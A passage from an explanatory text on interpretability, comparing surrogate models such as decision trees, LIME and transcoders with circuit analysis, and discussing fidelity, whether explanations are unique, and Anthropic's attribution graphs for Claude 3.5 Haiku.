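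Take a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A network with 20 hidden ReLU units can compute it. Every unit receives the sum s of the inputs, and the output is

s − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

which alternates between 1 and 0 as s counts up from 1. A tree, however, can't settle on an output until it has tested all 20 inputs, because changing any untested input would reverse the answer. It therefore needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. Stopping slightly earlier doesn't help. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, a tree with 19 tests on each path has half a million leaves and agrees with the network exactly half of the time.

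Counting rules are nearly as hard for trees to represent. A single unit can compute whether at least 11 of 21 conditions hold by subtracting 10 from the number that are true and checking whether the result is positive. An ordinary tree needs 705,432 leaves for the same rule. Vidal and Ferry describe a more compact alternative, the decision diagram, in which separate branches can rejoin. Here, branches with the same counts of true and false conditions can rejoin, so 121 tests are enough. TREPAN's m-of-n tests would fit the whole rule in one node.

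When the boundary slopes, as in the earlier credit example, a tree needs more leaves to follow it more closely. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square and the network approves everything above the diagonal. A tree that cuts the square into k equal columns and sets the best threshold in each disagrees with the network on 1/(4k) of the inputs. It needs 10 leaves for 95% fidelity, 50 for 99% and 500 for 99.9%.

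All of these numbers depend on the kind of surrogate. If a decision tree's tests can compare two inputs and its leaves can contain formulas, it needs only the test "is x1 larger than x2?" and two leaves to reproduce the network for |x1 − x2|. The numbers also depend on the inputs, since a network may behave much more simply on the cases it usually receives than on all possible ones.

### One surrogate for all inputs, or one for each

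A small global surrogate misses local detail, while a local surrogate captures it but has to be fitted again for every input. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, try to get the benefits of both. Their method, ILLUME, trains an extra neural network that produces a separate table of weights W(x) for each input x. Multiplying the input by this table gives a few new features. A single global surrogate, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, then predicts the black box's output from these features. If a logistic surrogate has coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on, the importance of input feature j at x is

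β₁Wⱼ₁(x) + β₂Wⱼ₂(x) + …

For the |x1 − x2| network, one new feature is enough. Let W(x) be (1, −1) when x1 is larger and (−1, 1) otherwise, and give the new feature a coefficient of 1. The surrogate then matches the network everywhere and gives the correct slopes on both sides of the diagonal. But the visible surrogate is small partly because the only difficult step, deciding which side the input is on, happens in the extra network, another black box that nobody reads.

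Piaggesi and colleagues tested the method on synthetic classifiers for which they knew the correct importance of every feature. In the table, correctness is the cosine similarity between an explanation's feature importances and the correct ones, so 1 means they point in the same direction. Since the surrogate's task is to predict the classifier's output, its accuracy here is also its fidelity.

| Features (informative ones) | ILLUME, accuracy | ILLUME, correctness | Plain logistic surrogate, accuracy | Plain logistic surrogate, correctness | LIME, correctness |
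|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (4) | 87.6% | 0.59 | 78.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 8 (8) | 79.9% | 0.48 | 73.2% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 16 (16) | 78.6% | 0.18 | 75.3% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 32 (16) | 77.5% | 0.13 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 64 (16) | 73.3% | 0.08 | 75.8% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

ILLUME matches the classifiers better than one fixed formula does, except with 64 features, where most of the features are noise. Its explanations are also better than LIME's throughout, but no method does well with 16 or more features. Between 4 and 16 features, ILLUME's accuracy drops by only nine points while the correctness of its explanations drops by more than two thirds, so a reader who checked only accuracy would miss most of the decline.

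When the surrogate's label differs from the black box's, ILLUME finds the nearest input that the black box labels the same way and the surrogate labels correctly, and returns the explanation for that input instead. Piaggesi and colleagues call this perfect fidelity. At an accuracy of 78.6%, about one explanation in five would be for a different input.

### Queries and computing time

A global surrogate needs queries only when it is built. With TREPAN's minimum of 1,000 examples per split, a tree with 15 splits takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Han and colleagues used 200,000 for each language model in their heart disease experiment. A local method needs new queries for every input. LIME is commonly set to 5,000 samples per input, so explaining 2,048 predictions takes about 10 million queries. That may be practical for a small network on one's own computer, but it is too expensive for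 a commercial language model whose provider charges for every query.

Fitting a global surrogate is usually quick. In simulations with numerical outcomes, Mairhöfer and colleagues found median times below 0.15 minutes for most methods. The median was 1.12 minutes for SLIM, which fits two linear formulas for every split it considers, and 2.59 minutes for ART. But on two of the benchmark sets, none of ART's ten runs finished within 24 hours.

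Piaggesi and colleagues found that LIME took an average of 8.3 seconds to produce a local explanation for an input with 8 features and 27.1 seconds for one with 32. They explained 2,048 inputs for each classifier, which would take 4.7 and 15.4 hours at those rates. With 16 features, ILLUME took about 8.5 seconds to train and then 4.5 milliseconds per input, or roughly 18 seconds for the whole set, including training. The 8.5 seconds covers only one training run, and the researchers had to try several settings to find good ones.

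### Why LIME's answers change

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. The difference can be large when there are very few samples. For example, the earlier network |z| has a true slope of 1 at z = 1, and the table gives the slope of LIME's line for three possible draws, all with a kernel width (σ, the size of the neighbourhood) of 2.

| Samples drawn | Network's outputs | Fitted slope |
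|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| −1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.50 |
| −2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.07 |

More queries reduce this variation, but slowly. Halving it takes about four times as many samples.

The kernel width causes a different problem, which more samples can't solve. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge, but to values that depend on the width. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives these values for a linear model. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's true slope, but the constant of proportionality depends on LIME's settings. For some settings it is zero, so LIME can miss a feature that matters.

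This can happen because LIME usually replaces each number in tabular data with a yes-or-no value for whether a sample falls in the same range as the input. With one feature, the coefficient is the weighted average output inside that range minus the weighted average outside it. Suppose the model's output equals the feature and the input is 5. One sample, at 5, falls inside the range, and two others, at 3 and 9, fall outside.

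| Kernel width | Weight of the sample at 3 | Weight of the sample at 9 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| 4.16 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.82 |

With a narrow kernel, the nearby sample at 3 dominates, and being in the range seems to raise the output. With a wide kernel, the sample at 9 counts almost as much, and being in the range seems to lower it. At some width in between, the feature seems to have no effect, although the output depends on nothing else.

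Piaggesi and colleagues measured a related kind of stability on 18 real data sets. They compared each input's explanation with those of up to 20 of its nearest neighbours that had the same predicted label, and recorded the lowest similarity. At its best settings, LIME scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of all the methods. SHAP, another local method, scored 0.37.

LIME's high score may not be a good sign, because an explanation that hardly changes from one input to the next would also score well. LIME came last on a second test, which measured whether differences between explanations follow differences between predictions. Its correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.66 for ILLUME. LIME's stability also varied more with its settings than ILLUME's did. The stability test compared neighbouring inputs, so it did not directly measure how much LIME's explanations change when someone runs it twice on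 the same input.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez sees the fragility of local explanations as a reason to at least combine them with global surrogates. But he acknowledges that decision trees have a similar weakness. A small change in the data can alter a split near the root, which changes everything below it.

### Rudin's objection and two replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that surrogates are a mistake at any level of fidelity. A perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary, while an imperfect one gives some wrong explanations, so people can't trust it or the model it describes. She recommends training a readable model on the data instead.

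Her point about perfect surrogates holds when the surrogate is readable and the person asking is free to switch models. A developer who discovers that a network computes |x1 − x2| should use the formula instead of the network. But a patient or an outside auditor can't replace a hospital's model, and would still benefit from an exact description of it.

Oh says in *Position* that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model. Páez similarly argues that a surrogate with all the missing detail restored would become the object it was supposed to explain. The tree with a million leaves is an example, but the formula |x1 − x2| is a counterexample, because it is exact and still much easier to read than the weights. How much a perfect surrogate would simplify the model therefore depends on the function the model computes.

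Most surrogates are imperfect, so the other half of Rudin's argument matters more in practice. A user who can query the network can easily fix part of the problem by comparing the two outputs for each prediction and ignoring the surrogate when they differ. But the surrogate can still mislead when they agree. The lender's network in the earlier example approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt is above 20, in thousands, and its surrogate tree requires an income above 40 and a debt below 13. Both reject an applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 14. According to the tree, reducing her debt to 12 would be enough. If she does so, the network still rejects her, because 42 − 24 is only 18.

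Páez defends small surrogates by comparing them to toy models in science, such as the ideal gas, which help people understand something without describing it accurately. He thinks a surrogate provides understanding if it helps people use the original model, influence its decisions and work out what would happen if the inputs changed. He requires that the surrogate approximate the original reasonably well and that user studies show people understand the surrogate. The lender's tree is a difficult case for this defence because it could meet both conditions and still give the applicant bad advice. Testing whether a surrogate provides understanding in Páez's sense therefore means also measuring how often a change that reverses the surrogate's decision reverses the network's.

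Páez's examples also support Rudin more than he suggests. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet on a data set of 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests with 64 features. Another is a list of rules for predicting strokes that performed about as well as several more complex models. Both are readable models trained on real outcomes, as Rudin recommends. Only the third, a tree for diabetes risk, was extracted from a black box, and it was less accurate than the forest it came from. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with this tree than with a list of rules. Páez notes that such studies are not routine. Of 117 papers that evaluated one popular kind of explanation, only 36 included users.

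Another defence of approximation, from Oh, is that scientists routinely learn from simplified models. A surrogate can be useful too if researchers state where it applies, know where it departs from the original and test the hypotheses they draw from it. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits. Oh sees no difference in principle between accepting a surrogate's errors and accepting those of a readable model trained on data, because that model is also only an approximation of the world.

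A surrogate approximates a model that itself approximates the world, so the errors can add up. If the model is right 90% of the time and the surrogate matches it 90% of the time, the surrogate might be right only 80% of the time. Oh also points out that people trust human experts whose explanations are partly made up after the fact. But this trust rests on the experts' record of good decisions, which doesn't make their explanations true.

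Oh limits the argument to scientific research, where a misleading surrogate leads to an experiment that fails to confirm its suggestion. Rudin is concerned with decisions about bail, credit and medical treatment, where the person affected may have no such test to catch the error. Her advice is easiest to follow when a simple model performs as well as a complex one, as the bail checklist did. Vidal and Ferry note that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, and even on handwritten digits, the soft decision tree made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

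## What matching behaviour shows about the mechanism

A surrogate can match a network's outputs and still compute them in a completely different way. The extreme case is a lookup table, a program that stores the network's output for every test input and returns that output when given the same input. The table has perfect fidelity on the test inputs, but it contains no features or intermediate steps that could correspond to anything inside the network.

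### Same outputs, same function, same mechanism

The small network for |x1 − x2| adds the outputs of two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). A lookup table could store its outputs for the four inputs made of 0s and 1s and return 0 for everything else. A rival network could have only one hidden unit and a direct path from the inputs to the output:

g(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2

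| Model | Outputs on the four inputs | Output at (2, 0) | Output at (2, 0) with ReLU(x1 − x2) switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One-unit network | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Lookup table | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | has no such unit |

The lookup table matches the original network on a sample but fails outside it, while the one-unit network matches it on every input. When x1 is larger, g is 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2), which equals x1 − x2, and when x2 is larger, only x2 − x1 remains. Querying the two networks can't distinguish them, yet they have different mechanisms, because switching off the same unit changes their outputs differently. Running that test requires access to the internals.

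Testing a surrogate on randomly drawn inputs can show that it rarely disagrees with the network, but can't prove that it never does. If the two match on 3,000 such inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs from the same source. But if the network behaves unusually on one input in a million, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such an input.

Agreement on every input wouldn't rule out a lookup table either, since a table with 1,048,576 rows could cover every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs. The network's size can rule one out, but that evidence about the mechanism comes from the architecture, not the outputs. The earlier network that tests whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1 has fewer than 500 weights and biases, far too few to store a million unrelated answers.

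Outputs are better evidence when a researcher has a short list of possible mechanisms and tests inputs on which those mechanisms would produce different outputs. For example, Gao and colleagues' model failed on long nested lists, where a mechanism that counted brackets exactly would have succeeded. The failure is evidence for averaging rather than exact counting, although an unlisted mechanism could also explain it.

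### Simplified models that fail on new kinds of input

Some researchers simplify one part of a network and keep the rest, instead of fitting a separate surrogate. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified copies still match the original on unfamiliar inputs. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect the network's computation.

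In one study, two-layer transformers were trained on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained models appeared to do this in two steps. The first attention layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second attended to the latest bracket at the right depth.

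Friedman and colleagues simplified the second step. In one version, they applied singular value decomposition to the attention layer's key and query vectors from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the strongest directions. In another, they clustered the vectors and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. In a third, they left the vectors unchanged but gave all attention to the highest-scoring token.

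They measured fidelity by counting how often the original and the copy made the same prediction, and by comparing their attention patterns. With only four directions left, the copy made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time on sequences whose bracket arrangement had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Someone who studied the copy would therefore have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

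The strongest directions mainly captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. This was often sufficient for familiar arrangements. On new ones, the copy tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one, because it had lost the finer information about depth.

The version that gave all its attention to one token failed in the opposite way. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original's accuracy was about 75% and the simplified version's was slightly higher. Simplifying its attention pattern required no data, so fitting a simplification to more varied data can't fully solve the problem, though Friedman and colleagues expect it to help in some cases.

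They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head, which helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the text, caused the largest drop in agreement with the original model. When they reduced this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified copy agreed with the original on 75% of the repeated-word predictions that the original got right in Java, and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

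The researchers found no gap for some unfamiliar inputs, including Java functions with deeper nesting and tasks where a model had to use a known verb in new commands. All the models were small, and each test simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

### When queries reveal the weights

For some networks, by contrast, queries reveal almost everything about the weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove that the outputs of many ReLU networks determine their weights, up to changes that don't affect the function. They credit earlier work with proving this for networks with one hidden layer, where the argument is easiest to follow.

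The slope of a ReLU network changes wherever one of its units switches on or off. Suppose a network has two inputs and a single hidden unit:

f(x1, x2) = 3 ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 2)

A researcher who knows only that the network has this form can vary x1 while keeping x2 fixed.

| x2 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 | x1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

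The slope changes at (1, 0) and at (2, 2). The straight line through these points is 2x1 − x2 = 2, which gives the unit's two weights and its bias in the ratio 2 : −1 : −2. Where the unit is active, the output rises by 6 for each increase of 1 in x1, so the weight on x1 times the output weight is 6.

The queries can't separate those two factors, because rescaling a unit's weights can leave the function unchanged. With several hidden units, each one usually adds its own line where the slope changes, and we can list the units in any order. Rescaling and reordering are the two ambiguities that always remain.

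In deeper networks, the boundary where a later unit switches on bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks with high accuracy, but sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. Queries cannot detect the effect of some weights. For example, if two connected units are never active at the same time, a small change to the weight between them leaves every output unchanged.

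The proof needs several assumptions:

- The network is fully connected, and its activation functions are made of straight pieces.
- The researcher can submit any real numbers as inputs and obtain exact outputs.
- Neighbouring regions of the input space have different linear formulas.
- The boundaries of connected units cross somewhere.

It also excludes a set of networks that a random choice of weights would almost never produce. The network for |x1 − x2| is one of them. Its two units switch at the same line, x1 = x2, so a researcher who counted lines would find one unit instead of two.

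These assumptions fit large language models badly. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so a user can't change it by a tiny amount to find where the slope changes. Attention uses smooth functions, which have no sharp changes of slope. Users often receive sampled text instead of exact scores, and Rolnick and Körding note that noise in the outputs is enough to make their method fail. Even in favourable conditions, the number of queries grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and large language models have billions of weights.

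Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations and stated assumptions leave only one possible value. The weights here are identifiable because the assumptions exclude most alternatives, including lookup tables. If we also allow a direct path from input to output, as in the one-unit network g, some ambiguity returns. ReLU(z) equals z + ReLU(−z) for every z, so we can no longer tell from the queries on which side of its line a unit is active.

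Recovering the weights also doesn't explain them. It only takes the researcher to the point where the direct route begins.

### Many explanations of one small network

Access to a network's internals does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list and test the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched it for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that it might use as intermediate steps.

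Researchers have tested two common strategies for finding the mechanism behind a network's behaviour. In one, the researcher first finds a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs after everything else is removed, and then assigns a logic gate to each of its units. In the other, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for units that behave like its steps. To check a match, the researcher runs the network on one input, copies the activations of the proposed units into a run on another input, and sees whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

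The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent gate assignments each, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect accuracy.

A unit with a graded activation can match more than one logic gate, depending on the cutoff for counting it as "on". Suppose a unit computes x1 + x2. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. In one of the trained networks, one unit counts as "A implies B" with a cutoff of 0.151 and as "neither A nor B" with a cutoff of 0.397, where A and B are the gates assigned to the units that feed it.

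The totals therefore overstate how many different mechanisms there are. Someone who read the weights would describe the unit as x1 + x2, which is exact and involves no cutoff. Some of the algorithm-first explanations also differ only in their labels. In an example from the appendix, two formulas for XOR use the same pairs of units but swap which activations count as 1. Other ambiguities are harder to dismiss. In the same example, either of two units can serve as "A or B", and the test does not distinguish between them.

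Larger networks were more ambiguous. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, possibly because computing more gates leaves fewer spare units. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit-first strategy, and less than 2% did under the algorithm-first one.

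### Circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might behave differently from toy networks, but several papers from 2026 suggest that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits is so large. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 connections out of 100, for example, so some very different choices will produce nearly the same output vector. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer.

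*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Non-uniqueness in real models therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

Different circuits might still be different views of one computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work that found this when researchers varied the input statistics but not the task. Its own experiments varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and proposes stability guarantees. A stable method would give everyone the same circuit, but if several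 circuits fit equally well, it could just be returning the same one each time.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions. If an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, having a second, equally useful one may not be a problem.

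Makelov and others (2023) argued that changing a direction in a model's activations can have the predicted effect by switching on a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They called this an "interpretability illusion", because the explanation predicts the effect but misrepresents the mechanism. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions by this definition. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov's team had set up training and evaluation.

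### Explanations as surrogates for chosen questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for probing classifiers. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none of the results differed significantly from those for copies of BERT with random weights.

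The proposed remedy is to treat every explanation as a surrogate. A researcher should specify the questions the explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The questions can be about outputs or about interventions, such as what the network would output if a certain unit were fixed at 1. The best explanation has the lowest average error. If several are equally good, the researcher should report all of them.

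An example in the appendix shows how much the choice of questions matters. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits that keep some of the units and fix the rest at 0.

| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
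| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the questions are only about outputs, three circuits make no errors. Preferring the smallest excludes the correct circuit and leaves a tie between A and B. When the questions also include interventions on single units, only the circuit with both units makes no errors.

Someone who wrongly accepted "A only" might remove A to stop the network from outputting 1, but the network would still use B.

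The kind of intervention also affects which components are found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two common tests. One corrupts a component during a normal run and checks whether the output changes. The other restores a component during a corrupted run and checks whether the output recovers. Only the restoration test finds both components when either one is enough, as here, and only the corruption test finds both when the network needs them together.

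### What is left of the two routes

Even if every explanation is a surrogate, the direct and indirect routes differ in which questions they can answer. A model fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs can be tested on any input, but it can't be used to predict what happens when someone switches off unit A in the network, because nothing in the model corresponds to A. Access to the internals lets us ask such questions, and adding them often rules out explanations that answered the earlier ones correctly, though more than one explanation may remain.

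The best reply for the direct route is that the weights are not a surrogate, since they specify exactly what the network does on every input and under every intervention. When we derive |x1 − x2| from the two units' weights, we prove that the formula holds for all inputs, and we also know what happens if either unit is switched off. The one-unit network g has the same outputs but does not reproduce the effects of switching off each of the two units. On this view, the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found comes from criteria that let an explanation ignore parts of the network or that force graded activations into yes-or-no gates. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for every part and justify anything it leaves out.

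This reply works for networks that someone can read completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* denies only that the usual evidence is enough to identify the particular algorithm a network implements. In large networks, researchers read the strongest connections, set aside many small ones, and test the result on a sample of inputs. Their explanation is therefore an inference, and leaving out different connections could produce a different explanation. More interventions would help, but nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish between the competing explanations, especially if a backup pathway is active only in some contexts. A complete list of weights would avoid this problem but wouldn't explain anything to a reader.

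Another response is to make the explanation part of the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, its activations pass through a module with thousands of labelled concepts, so each token's score is an exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The company reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

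The sum describes a real step in the computation, so it avoids the lookup-table problem for that step. It doesn't explain how the earlier transformer layers determine which concepts are active.

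## Surrogates fitted to a network's internal layers

A surrogate fitted only to a network's final outputs has no parts that correspond to the network's layers. Some researchers therefore fit a surrogate to each internal layer, then read the surrogates' weights to trace how features connect. This combines indirect and direct interpretability, because they fit the surrogates to recorded inputs and outputs but trace the connections through weights. Those weights belong to the surrogates, so researchers still have to test the connections on the original network.

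### Fitting a transcoder to one layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this approach on the MLP layers of language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their surrogate is called a transcoder. It is a wide layer, trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping most of its own units inactive. For an input x, it computes

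z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate it. The feature adds to the output its activation times its decoder vector, a column of W_dec. A transcoder usually has far more features than x has coordinates, so features in superposition can each have their own entry in z.

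Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

Suppose the MLP layer outputs (4, 1) and λ is 0.1. A transcoder that outputs (3, 1) using two features with activations 2 and 0.5 has a loss of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. One that outputs exactly (4, 1) using 20 features, each with activation 1, has a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. Training favors the less accurate transcoder because it uses fewer features, which is the usual tradeoff of fidelity for readability.

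A sparse autoencoder has the same structure, but it reproduces its own input instead of the layer's output, so it finds features without showing how the MLP layer turns one into another. To trace a feature across the layer, a researcher must work through the original neurons, whose effects depend on the input, as in the network for |x1 − x2|.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are as readable as those of an autoencoder. They shuffled together 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M and judged each feature by the texts that activated it most, without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, a difference too small to suggest that either kind is more readable. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

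### A connection computed from weights

Take two features, A and B, from an early transcoder and one feature, C, from a later one. The residual stream has three coordinates in this invented example:

```
A, decoder vector:   (2, 1,  0)
B, decoder vector:   (0, 1, -1)
C, encoder vector:   (1, 0,  1)
```

The strength of the connection from A to C is the dot product of A's decoder vector and C's encoder vector, which is 2. From B to C it is −1. Nobody has to run the model to find these numbers, and they are the same for every input. Only the activations change:

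| Token | Activation of A | Activation of B | A's contribution to C | B's contribution to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| second | 1 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With no bias and no other inputs, C has activation 4 on the first token and 0 on the second. Each contribution is an activation, which depends on the input, multiplied by a fixed connection strength.

Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding vector shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings. Attention heads complicate this analysis because the amount of information a head moves between tokens depends on its attention scores, which change with the text.

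To explain a feature in a later layer, Dunefsky and colleagues find its strongest contributors on a given input and keep only those, then do the same for each contributor, and so on back to the tokens.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to whole models at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(1), a(2) and so on are the activations of the features in each layer, the reconstruction of layer 3 is

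W(1→3) a(1) + W(2→3) a(2) + W(3→3) a(3)

where each W is a separate decoder matrix. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats a step over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer.

However, the shorter chain may also misrepresent the model. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer version omits it.

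Substituting the transcoder for all of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Their largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. On test prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered this figure, but the test also excluded the original's mistakes, so it didn't measure whether the replacement reproduces them, as a faithful surrogate should.

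A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so researchers adjust it to each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep the residual stream at a standard size, at their values from the original run. The adjusted copy, called the local replacement model, then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

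This exact match is no evidence about the mechanism, because the correction would produce it for any transcoder, however bad. Suppose someone fits a two-feature surrogate to the |x1 − x2| network using only inputs of 0 and 1, and gets

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The surrogate gives the correct outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its training error is zero. At (2, 0) it gives 0, while the network gives 2. Adding an error term of 2 makes them agree there. But if x1 rises to 3, the network's output rises to 3, while the corrected surrogate's falls to 1.

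### Attribution graphs and interventions

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

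The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "36+59=" contains parallel pathways. One computes the last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. The pathways combine near the end to give 95.

To test a graph, the researchers change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. They usually reverse a group of features, setting each activation to the negative of its original value. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the last-digit pathway, while the size estimates mostly remained. The model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The tests therefore support the two pathways well, but not this account of exactly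 how the digits combine.

These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed several features together and typically chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests leave out any effect the changes would have on attention.

Their broader checks gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model (1 would mean the same ranking). When they made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the layers more accurately, but there were signs that they predicted the effects of changes slightly worse.

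A transcoder only has to imitate a layer's output, whereas Braun and colleagues' parameter subcomponents must add up to the original weights.

### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

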